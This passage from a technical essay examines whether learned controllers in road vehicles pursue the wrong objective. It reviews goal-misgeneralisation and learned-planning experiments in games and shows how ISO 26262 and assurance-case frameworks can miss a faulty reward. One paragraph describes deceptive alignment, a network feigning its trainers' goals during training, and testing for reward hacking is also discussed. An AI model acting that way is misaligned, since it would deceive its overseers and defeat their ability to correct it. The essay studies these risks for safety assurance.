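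All this was conjecture in 2019. The paper contains no example of a mesa-optimiser that arose in training, and it predicts that mesa-optimisers will appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

### The coin at the end of the level

A network can pursue the wrong goal without searching for anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged competently but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

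Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A car that drives smoothly to the wrong place shows goal misgeneralisation, while one that stops because it cannot handle the situation shows a failure of capability.

The wrong goal in CoinRun could have been "go right" or "go to the wall". To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the system also contained a critic, a second output that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. A single training run with a correct reward had produced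 two different wrong goals in the same system, so a developer who used the critic to check the policy would have been comparing one wrong goal with another.

A small change to the training levels sometimes appears to fix the problem. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a growing area of the corner, and the agent kept using location as its guide until the area was quite large.

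A developer also has to know what to vary. For the signal policy, the equivalent of moving the coin is adding a training run with the longest queue in the south, but a developer would think of this only after noticing the coincidence. *CoinRun* (2023) tries a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there. If a road controller did this, its policy would change after its safety review.

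In a third game the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It had come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. None of this behaviour requires an internal search. A network that simply moves right whenever the way is clear would also run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

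### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Evidence that networks can learn to plan comes largely from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, without a built-in model of the rules or a hand-coded search algorithm. The network has memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

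The researchers first looked in the network for information about future moves. For each square of the board, a probe (a very simple classifier) took the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for that square and predicted in which direction a box would next leave it, if at all. Other probes predicted the player's own path. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had computed something that a simple classifier could not extract from the board. The predicted pushes usually joined up into routes. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when they proved to be blocked. The plans improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

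A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the plans changed the player's behaviour. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and 200 more with a short and a long way to push a box. They altered the network's memory so that it marked the short way as unused and the first step of the long way as planned. Alterations in the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random alterations of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively.

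Those levels were handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels and found a weaker effect. On average, they could make a box go in a chosen direction 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if any of the alternative directions worked without ruining the puzzle. The player also often walks in circles at the start of a level, although each step loses it 0.1 points. Making it wait for six steps first removed about three quarters of these circles. The circling apparently gives the network time to finish its plan, which would have been hard to predict from the reward.

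In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the internal workings of the same trained network. They identified 59 of its 96 memory channels as storing routes. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The connections between the channels extend a route square by square, send a negative signal back along it from an obstacle, and let the stronger of two routes suppress the weaker. The researchers conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one.

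The network's objective differs a little from the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the values the network assigns to routes don't depend on their length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter route connects box and target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes, but they consider the difference benign in ordinary play.

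The 2024 study had concluded nearly the opposite about the same network. A probe for the value of a plan had failed, so the study reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search, in the sense of generating several plans, valuing each and selecting the best. The later work answers much of that doubt, because it found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. It is harder to say whether the strength of a route amounts to an objective "explicitly represented within the system", as the 2019 definition requires, because the preference for short routes comes from timing.

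### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban is a small game, and the network in the last two studies has only about 1.3 million parameters. The chess program Leela Chess Zero uses a network with 109 million, normally together with a hand-written search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a smaller version does not.

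For each chess puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added. They ran the network on both boards and copied its internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the correct move then became less likely, that square had held information the network needed. In the middle layers, the most important square was the one where the player would move after the opponent's reply. Copying its values lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, lowered them by 0.55 on average. A probe could also read the later move from the network with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports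 that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

A network may find the right plan and not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the chess network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead was still working in these positions. The late layers favoured safer play, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Shifting the network's internal values against this preference led it to solve 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. The training target would have given almost all the weight to the correct move, so the objective did not favour caution in these positions. The network had learned caution, which is usually good in chess, and generalised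 it too far.

None of the CoinRun, Sokoban and chess studies shows a network that searches competently for plans to reach a seriously wrong goal, which is the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues. The CoinRun agents pursued a wrong goal, but the researchers did not look for planning in them. The Sokoban and chess networks plan, but mostly towards what their training rewarded.

### From games to traffic controllers

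All these networks play games, so applying the 2019 conditions to traffic is an inference, not a finding. The Interstate 24 policy uses five readings to choose one of five speed limits. If we divide each of the two speeds into 8 bands and each of the two occupancies into 10, and allow 5 values for the downstream limit, there are $8 \times 10 \times 8 \times 10 \times 5 = 32{,}000$ combinations. A table could store an answer for each, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model that learns a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser. A network also interpolates between the table's entries, but it would gain little from search. The readings also cover too little of the road for the network to predict where a jam will move.

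Such a policy could still have learned the wrong goal in the CoinRun sense. Suppose that slow traffic in the simulator was always dense. A policy that warns of dense traffic and one that warns of slow traffic would have earned the same reward. On an icy morning, when a few cars crawl along far apart, the policy that warns of dense traffic would show 70. The speed-matching guard would not correct this, because it changes a 70 only when occupancy is high. An assessor could check for this hypothetical fault by feeding the policy low speeds with low occupancies and seeing which limits it shows. Because the policy has so few inputs, testing them systematically is far more useful than looking for a hidden planner.

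A large driving network comes closer to meeting almost all of the conditions. It encounters much more varied situations, has to anticipate what other people will do, and may have memory. However, it must respond within a fraction of a second. Hubinger and colleagues would expect that limit to discourage search, but the chess network does some look-ahead in a single pass.

How much a driving network would benefit from learning to search depends on the rest of the software. If hand-written code already compares candidate paths, a second search inside the network would add less, and the objective is in the code's cost function, where a reviewer at least knows to look for it. A network trained by reinforcement learning to output the path or steering directly, without such code, would benefit more from developing its own search.

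Finding a plan in such a network would be harder than in the game-playing networks. Sokoban and chess are played on squares, and both networks store information about each square in a matching place, so researchers could guess where a future move would show up and what it would look like. A driving network that works from camera images may not have this kind of layout. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation after several studies.

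### Is the idea needed?

A sceptic can accept all the experimental results and still doubt that mesa-optimisation matters for road safety. A car that competently drives to the wrong place is just as dangerous to pedestrians whether it uses search or learned habits, and CoinRun shows that habits are enough to produce this kind of failure. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one, so an assessor can hardly be asked to rule out mesa-optimisation.

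Search changes where problems are likely to appear. A policy that plans can competently put together a sequence of actions it never produced in training, whereas a policy made of habits tends to act in new situations much as it did in training. The 2024 Sokoban study found a mild example. The network had learned on 10-by-10 grids, and after the researchers replaced its output stage, it solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were larger in both directions. This ability is a benefit if the network has the right goal, but if the goal is wrong, tests under familiar conditions would reveal even less about what the network might do elsewhere.

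The only clear difference found so far between reward and learned objective in these planning networks, a missing penalty for each step, was harmless. This supports the sceptic only up to a point, because the Sokoban experiments did not separate the targets from some other feature that had always accompanied them, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level. A wrong goal would therefore have been hard to detect. The chess result also supports the sceptic, because the network moved out of habit instead of following its plan. But this means that someone who had found the look-ahead and confirmed that it aimed at checkmate would still have mispredicted the move.

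Deceptive alignment is the most alarming version of the theory and the most doubtful in this setting. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a capable network that has a different objective but learns to behave as its trainers want for as long as training might otherwise change that objective. The network would have to represent that it is being trained and what would follow from failing. A network whose inputs are two speeds, two occupancies and a neighbouring speed limit receives none of that information. The possibility is harder to rule out in principle for a large driving network, but none of the experiments on coins, boxes or chess pieces tested for it.

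## Why ordinary safety review misses the objective

Car makers review their software for safety, mostly under ISO 26262, but rarely look inside a network for its goals. ISO 26262 is an international standard for functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics. The first edition, published in 2011, assumed that engineers would program the software or generate its code from models. A second edition followed in 2018. A learned component can pass the standard's usual steps without anyone reading the reward function used to train it.

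### A cruise controller under review

Suppose a supplier trains a small neural network to replace the decision logic in an adaptive cruise control. For every second of simulated driving, the reward is

$$r = -a^2 - k\,(v_{set} - v)$$

where $a$ is the acceleration in metres per second squared, $v$ is the speed and $v_{set}$ the speed the driver chose, both in metres per second, and $k$ is a weight. The first term favours a smooth ride and the second favours getting back to the set speed.

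The car has been following a lorry at 80 kilometres an hour, with the cruise control set to 120, when the lorry leaves the lane. The car now has to gain $\Delta v = 11.1$ metres per second. At a constant acceleration this takes $\Delta v / a$ seconds. If we ignore discounting, the penalties add up to

$$a\,\Delta v + \frac{k\,\Delta v^2}{2a}$$

which is smallest when $a = \sqrt{k\,\Delta v/2}$. With $k = 0.18$, the best acceleration is 1 metre per second squared and the car is back at 120 after 11 seconds. With $k = 0.007$, it is about 0.2 and the car needs 56 seconds. In that time a driver behind who keeps to 120 gains about 310 metres on the car, compared with about 60 metres in the first case, so many more drivers have to brake or change lanes. The supplier chose 0.007 because it gave the smoothest ride.

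The review begins with a hazard analysis, in which analysts list the ways the function could malfunction and injure someone. For the cruise control, they list braking or accelerating for no reason and failing to brake behind a slower car. They do not list the slow return to 120, because the network is doing what its training rewarded. According to the British standards body BSI's catalogue entry *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*, ISO 26262 does not address how well a system, such as adaptive cruise control, performs when nothing is broken.

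An analyst could still raise the possibility of a bad reward. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argued that the existing guidelines cover hazards from a bad reward, because engineers can trace them to a fault as they would any other hazard. Its hypothetical example is a car that avoids the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting weaknesses in its own sensors. But the analyst would first have to recognise that the reward can be faulty.

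Next, the analysts grade each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation occurs, E1 to E4) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm, C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table for combining these grades. If no grade is zero, the result depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM ("quality management"), which requires no special safety measures.

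Hard braking for no reason on a motorway might be rated S3, E4 and C2, which makes it ASIL C. The car maker assigns this hazard and the other two to a hand-written guard that limits acceleration and braking and enforces a minimum gap. The network then counts as a comfort function and is graded QM. If anyone had listed the slow return to speed as a hazard, a defensible rating would have been S2, E4 and C1, which adds up to 7 and makes it ASIL A.

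Engineers then turn the safety goals into requirements for the system and its software, write the software, and test each level against its requirements. This process, the V-model, assumes that the requirements specify the behaviour completely. In place of complete requirements, a learned component has training examples or, in reinforcement learning, a simulator and a reward. In this case, the engineers require the car to keep the minimum gap and never exceed the set speed. Nobody writes down how soon the car should regain that speed, and the reward stays in a settings file at the supplier.

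If a network counts as a software unit, the standard calls for code inspection and a measurement of structural coverage. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) notes, however, that some of the standard's requirements cannot apply to machine learning. The inspectors read a short program that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The program is identical for $k = 0.18$ and $k = 0.007$. Only the weights differ, and nobody could tell how fast the car will accelerate by reading thousands of them.

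Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have executed. In ordinary code, low coverage means some behaviour is untested. A neural network's program has hardly any branches, so a single short drive executes nearly all of it. Coverage is therefore almost 100 per cent even if the tests never included a lorry leaving its lane. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that become active instead. This measures how much of the network the tests have exercised, but not whether its objective is right.

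Finally, the supplier's acceptance tests measure mean squared acceleration and the average shortfall from the set speed, both taken from the reward, and the network passes. A test driver's remark that the car feels sluggish goes to the comfort team. The safety case brings together the hazards, grades, requirements and test results, and every document is in order, but nobody has asked what the network was trained to maximise.

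### How much of the standard still applied

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, of which 34 concerned individual software units. About 40 per cent of those 34 did not apply to machine learning at all because they deal with written code, such as a rule against reusing variable names.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every requirement in the software part of the same edition, this time counting 83 methods. For each integrity level $a$, they gave a method $m$ a weight $R(m,a)$ of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it recommends it. They set $C(m)$ to 1 if the method remained usable and 0 if not, and calculated the usable share:

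$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

They did this separately for verification methods, such as inspections and formal proofs, and for testing methods. The averages over the four levels were:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

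Many trained networks have neither a full specification nor an interpretable implementation. The table has no row for that combination, but a method that needs neither must remain usable in both of the rows where one is missing. This leaves at most 26% of the verification methods and between 49% and 52% of the testing methods.

A usable method may still fail to find the fault. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, point out that the earlier assessments did not cover how effective the techniques are against the new kinds of failure. For instance, the cruise controller can easily be tested against its requirements, but it passes despite its fault.

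Salay and Czarnecki proposed several new requirements to fill the gaps. One was to analyse the training procedure, including the "representation of safety in the loss function" (the loss is the quantity that training reduces). That they had to add this requirement suggests that the software part of the 2011 edition had no equivalent. Another was to analyse why each test passed or failed, since a network can pass for the wrong reason. They were writing about supervised learning, but a review of the loss function extends naturally to the reward.

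The counts are for an edition that ISO has since replaced, but Radlak and colleagues found that the 2018 edition did not cover the specific properties of machine learning either. A companion standard, ISO 21448, has made more difference for the cruise controller because it covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. An analyst who thought of the slow return to speed could now record it under that standard. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems and models, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and its conventional parts.

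### Routes past the review

The way companies divide their work can also keep a learned component from getting a thorough review, whatever the standard requires. Some of the ways this happens are documented, while others are inferences from how companies handle similar parts.

The best documented way safety review misses the objective is by giving a component a low grade. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm report that companies often exclude AI components graded QM from rigorous safety evaluation. They give no count, but they work through an example. In hands-off driving, a perception system determines whether the road is suitable and may wrongly let the driver release the wheel. They graded this function QM in their hazard analysis on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for the car. In a second analysis, which covered hazards that arise without a malfunction,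 they found a hazard rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability.

Under the standard's table, a hazard rated S2 and C2 is QM only if the situation is rare (E1 or E2). At E3 it would be ASIL A. The driver's responsibility is not one of the three factors, and controllability depends on whether people can avoid the harm.

We infer that a label such as "efficiency" or "decision support" leads to a low grade. The Interstate 24 policy, for instance, is part of a decision-support system but sets speed limits without waiting for an operator. ISO 26262 applies only to vehicles, so its speed-limit signs would fall under other rules. Radlak and colleagues say that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, recommends against using AI algorithms. That recommendation may give developers a reason to argue that a learned component has no safety function.

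Companies can also treat the trained weights as configuration data. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes an aviation example. The engineers store the weights as a "parameter data item", and the on-board computer verifies a checksum when it starts up. The checksum shows that the aircraft is using the approved weights, but it would also match if those weights were bad. This project covers that gap by requiring the engineers to verify the implementation against its machine-learning requirements. But in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) warn that trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and that aviation's certification process is not adapted to this.

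For road vehicles, this route is an inference. A car maker could file the weights with ordinary calibration values, such as $K_p$ and $K_i$ in conventional cruise control. An engineer can explain the effect of doubling $K_p$, but not of doubling one weight out of ten thousand. Radlak and colleagues recommend treating the frozen weights as a product of software design, which would keep them within the main review.

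Giving the safety credit to a guard is a well-documented design proposal. Salay and Czarnecki describe a safety envelope, in which a hand-written component provides all the safety-critical functions and sets the limits within which the learned component optimises behaviour. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a run-time monitor as the safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires, and as a path to certifying AI in the most safety-critical applications. Reviewers who accept this argument may see no need to examine the learned component's objective.

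The evidence of acceptance tests that repeat the training measure comes from perception systems, and it is an inference that car makers test controllers the same way. In the lane-detection example by Radlak and colleagues, engineers train a network until it reaches predefined performance figures, then test it on new images against the same kind of figures. This is reasonable when people can mark where the lane really is. It is more dangerous for a controller, because the reward may itself be wrong. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect its own test data, which would expose a network that had merely memorised its training data. But the team would still pass the cruise controller if it measured squared acceleration on new roads.

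Supplier secrecy is documented for general-purpose language models. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, explain that companies that build such a model into a car have minimal access to its technical specification and little control over how its developer trained it. Secrecy about the reward is an inference for a controller built for one car maker. ISO 26262 has a process for work shared between companies, which BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists alongside change management. A car maker could therefore require the supplier to include the reward in what it delivers.

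Radlak and colleagues think that learned systems will very likely need updates after approval, throughout a product's life. In their lane-keeping example, retraining on newly discovered scenes is itself a safety requirement. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier assessment. One can infer that a new objective could pass unnoticed as a minor update. Changing $k$ from 0.18 to 0.007 would leave the program, its interfaces and the size of the network untouched, and a change request might describe it only as "retrained for comfort". Careful change management would prevent this if the reward was under change control.

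### When a guard is enough

Safety engineers have a good answer to much of this. Nobody can review every component with equal rigour, so they grade components by function and focus on those whose failure would hurt someone. A simple guard is also much easier to check than a network. If the guard blocks everything dangerous, a bad objective can at worst waste fuel or annoy the driver, so a safety review of the reward would add nothing.

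This argument is sound under a condition that is easy to state. Let $G$ be the set of behaviours that the guard permits and $H$ the set of behaviours that lead to a hazard. If

$$G \cap H = \varnothing$$

then the network cannot cause a hazard, whatever it was trained to maximise. If the two sets overlap, the objective matters, because training may favour exactly the permitted behaviours that are dangerous.

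Salay and Czarnecki set a similar condition for a safety envelope. Engineers must be able to strengthen the safety requirement until they can specify it completely, even if they cannot specify everything the component should do. For example, nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, but a car that avoids every object also avoids every pedestrian. If engineers can write only a partial specification, the checks cover only what it specifies.

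If the sensors work and the guard brakes in time, a minimum gap fully prevents the cruise controller from following too closely, but it does not prevent the slow return to speed. The engineers could add a minimum acceleration for when the lane ahead is clear, but on a wet bend, or when another car is about to merge, speeding up might be more dangerous than staying slow. A guard is easy to write for an action that is always dangerous, but much harder to write when too little and too much are both dangerous and the safe amount depends on the situation.

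The condition can also fail if the guard depends on the same equipment as the network. Radlak and colleagues describe two lane detectors that are meant to back each other up but share a camera, so a camera fault could disable both. If the cruise controller and its guard use the same radar, and that radar misses a motorcycle, neither will brake for it.

The hardest part is knowing what belongs in $H$. In practice, engineers compare the guard with the hazard list, and in this review the list contained only malfunctions. The guard covered all of them, so the check passed, although neither the list nor the guard included the slow return to speed. A reviewer who had read the reward could have found it in a few minutes with the calculation above. Reading the objective is therefore worthwhile even when the guard alone is meant to ensure safety, because it can reveal hazards that the guard has to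 cover.

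## Safety standards and assurance cases for machine learning

When a reviewer works out from a reward that a car will regain its speed too slowly, an assurance case can provide a place to record the finding and oblige a developer to answer it. Several recent standards and guidance documents require or recommend an assurance case for learned components, but they differ in how much of the training it should cover.

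### A case for a speed controller

An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car keeps a safe gap". An argument breaks the claim down into narrower ones and gives reasons why these are enough. Evidence, such as a test report, a calculation or a proof, supports the narrowest claims. Assumptions are statements that the case relies on but doesn't support. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adopt a common definition under which a safety case concerns a given application in a given environment, so a case for motorways doesn't cover city streets.

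For the learned cruise controller whose reward set a smooth ride against a prompt return to the set speed, the main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. A short invented case could support it like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not hit the vehicle ahead | Analysis and tests of the hand-written guard | The radar detects every vehicle, including motorcycles |
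| The car does not endanger traffic behind it | Tests of how soon it regains its set speed | Simulated drivers brake and overtake much as real ones do |
| The reward favours behaviour that meets both claims above | Calculation of the best behaviour under the reward | Training gets close to that best behaviour |
| The supplier trained the installed network on the reviewed reward | Training records and a checksum | The records are complete |

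The calculation in the third row is short. Suppose the safety requirements are that the car regains its set speed within 20 seconds and never accelerates harder than 2 metres per second squared, for speed gaps of up to 60 kilometres an hour (16.7 metres per second). With the same simplification of constant acceleration as before, the best acceleration under the reward is $\sqrt{k\,\Delta v/2}$ and the time needed is $\sqrt{2\,\Delta v/k}$. Both are greatest at the largest gap, so the requirements become limits on the weight $k$:

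$$k \ge \frac{2\,\Delta v}{20^2} \approx 0.083, \qquad k \le \frac{2 \times 2^2}{\Delta v} \approx 0.48$$

The weight of 0.18 is within this range, and the supplier's weight of 0.007 is far below it. The road tests in the second row are still necessary because a network can fall short of the best behaviour or learn a different goal. Without the second row and its requirement, a developer could truthfully complete the other three rows for a car that takes 56 seconds to regain its speed.

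### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, designed AMLAS so that developers build the assurance case alongside the component. It has 17 activities in six stages:

| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
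| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements from stage 1 | Requirements that developers can train and test against; results of checking them |
| 3. Data management | The requirements from stage 2 | Data requirements with a justification; separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements, development data and internal test data | The trained model, a development log and internal test results |
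| 5. Verification | Requirements, verification data and the model | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | The model, system requirements and descriptions, and operational scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous outputs |

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. Together, the completed patterns form the assurance case for the component. If verification fails, the developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data or reconsider a requirement.

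Stage 2 turns a requirement about the world into one about a model's output. In the York example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Part of this becomes a rule that no box the model draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.

The top-level argument in AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements passed to the component are correct, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the justification to the safety case for the whole system. This is sensible, since machine-learning developers are rarely the right people to decide how slowly a car may drive on a motorway. But the assumption matters a great deal for objectives. If the hazard analysis lists only malfunctions, nobody writes a requirement about regaining speed, and none of the six AMLAS stages would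 supply it. Stage 2 checks the model's requirements, but it compares them with the same incomplete list.

The guidance focuses on supervised learning that ends before the product goes into use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that other kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, may still benefit from its advice on requirements and data.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that a list of malfunctions leaves out because nothing in the vehicle has broken. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance, and for the triggering conditions that turn them into hazards. For the cruise controller, the insufficiency is the missing requirement on regaining speed, and the triggering condition is a lorry that leaves the lane while faster cars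 approach from behind.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to handle known hazardous scenarios, and use analysis, simulation and road driving to search for unknown ones. The slow return to speed starts out unknown, and a test fleet might drive for weeks before anyone recognised it as a hazard. Someone could infer it from the reward sooner, but that depends on whether the company regards the reward as part of the specification.

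### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a lifecycle for AI systems in road vehicles to the existing standards. Developers derive safety requirements, design and train the system, manage its data, verify and validate it, and build an assurance argument from the results. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example written for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a component that finds traffic signs in camera images. Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS.

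The requirements begin with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use this figure and the number of signs on the road to derive the permitted chance of missing any single sign. They also work out how many frames the rest of the car needs before it can respond, and how far from the sign it must start braking. The detector must then find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and falsely report a sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.

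At an assumed 20 frames a second, a one per cent limit on false detections permits a false stop sign every five seconds. The car is safe only if the software that decides whether to brake waits for several detections. If it waited for three in a row and the errors were independent, a false stop would happen about once in 14 hours of driving. But errors in neighbouring frames are seldom independent, because an advertisement that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

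Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes. The model must also reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and on damaged or partly hidden signs. A single score has the same problem as a reward with several terms, because fewer false signs can offset missed ones. The developers must therefore justify why 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements.

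The car is for the United Kingdom, but the data come from about 52,000 images of German roads, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain. The data requirements include an equal number of samples of each sign, but images of signs for particular wild animals are scarce, so the team merges these signs into one class. This is harmless if the car should respond to a deer sign and a cattle sign in the same way. However, it changes the objective, because training no longer rewards the model for telling them apart, and the records list this change as a decision about data.

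After training many models, the team chooses one of those with the best available trade-offs between missed signs and false detections, considering how each kind of error would affect the car, and records its reasons in the development log. At this step, the team has to state how bad a missed sign is compared with an unnecessary stop.

People who took no part in development then assemble the verification images, including difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. The team combines tests with formal verification and finds that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evidence to support confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. This requirement comes closest to the problem of a learned goal, but good scores on ordinary images would not meet it, since the agents that ran past the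 coin also did well until somebody moved the coin.

### From recognising signs to choosing speeds

In the BSI example, the software that decides when to brake is outside the AI system. If a learned component makes that decision instead, the assurance case requires different evidence.

Engineers cannot label the one correct acceleration for each tenth of a second of a drive the way they can label a stop sign in an image, because many accelerations could be acceptable, depending on what the car does next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers therefore have to judge sequences of actions instead of single ones. The component's safety requirements also overlap with those for the whole vehicle. The two sets may be identical if the network controls everything, while a network that only steers shares fewer requirements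 with the vehicle.

A controller's training data also depend on its own actions, which determine the situations it meets next, whereas a sign detector doesn't alter the photographs it learns from. The cruise controller with a weight of 0.007 would spend much of its training slowly regaining speed and would rarely accelerate briskly near other cars. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the reward and the data and leave it for future work.

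The specification changes most when a component is learned. The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions, and India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to this text, the choice of training data, together with the loss function if there is one, replaces a formal specification of how the system should behave. For a learned controller, the simulator and the reward fill that role. Safety engineers routinely review specifications, so this seems the strongest argument for requiring them to review rewards too.

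### Where AMLAS-RL deals with the reward

Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages, but the reward comes into five of them:

| Stage | Main change from AMLAS | Treatment of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | None | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements concern sequences of actions | Engineers look for requirements that would be hard to express in it |
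| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the three datasets | It shows whether learning is progressing, and little about overall behaviour |
| 4. Model learning | Candidate models may have different rewards | Developers write it and record it in the log |
| 5. Verification | An independent team follows its own plan | Tests look for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | The error log covers sequences | Engineers look for bad habits that it did not discourage |

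This clearly improves on guidance that mentions only datasets, but no stage requires a separate person to approve the reward before training starts. Testing in the later stages covers the reward's effects, so it depends on somebody thinking of the right test.

The York example shows what a separate review could add. A simulated delivery vehicle starts with 250 units of energy, uses one per step, and has to reach a goal before they run out. It must reach the goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, collide with an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. The vehicle is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and penalised 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

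| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
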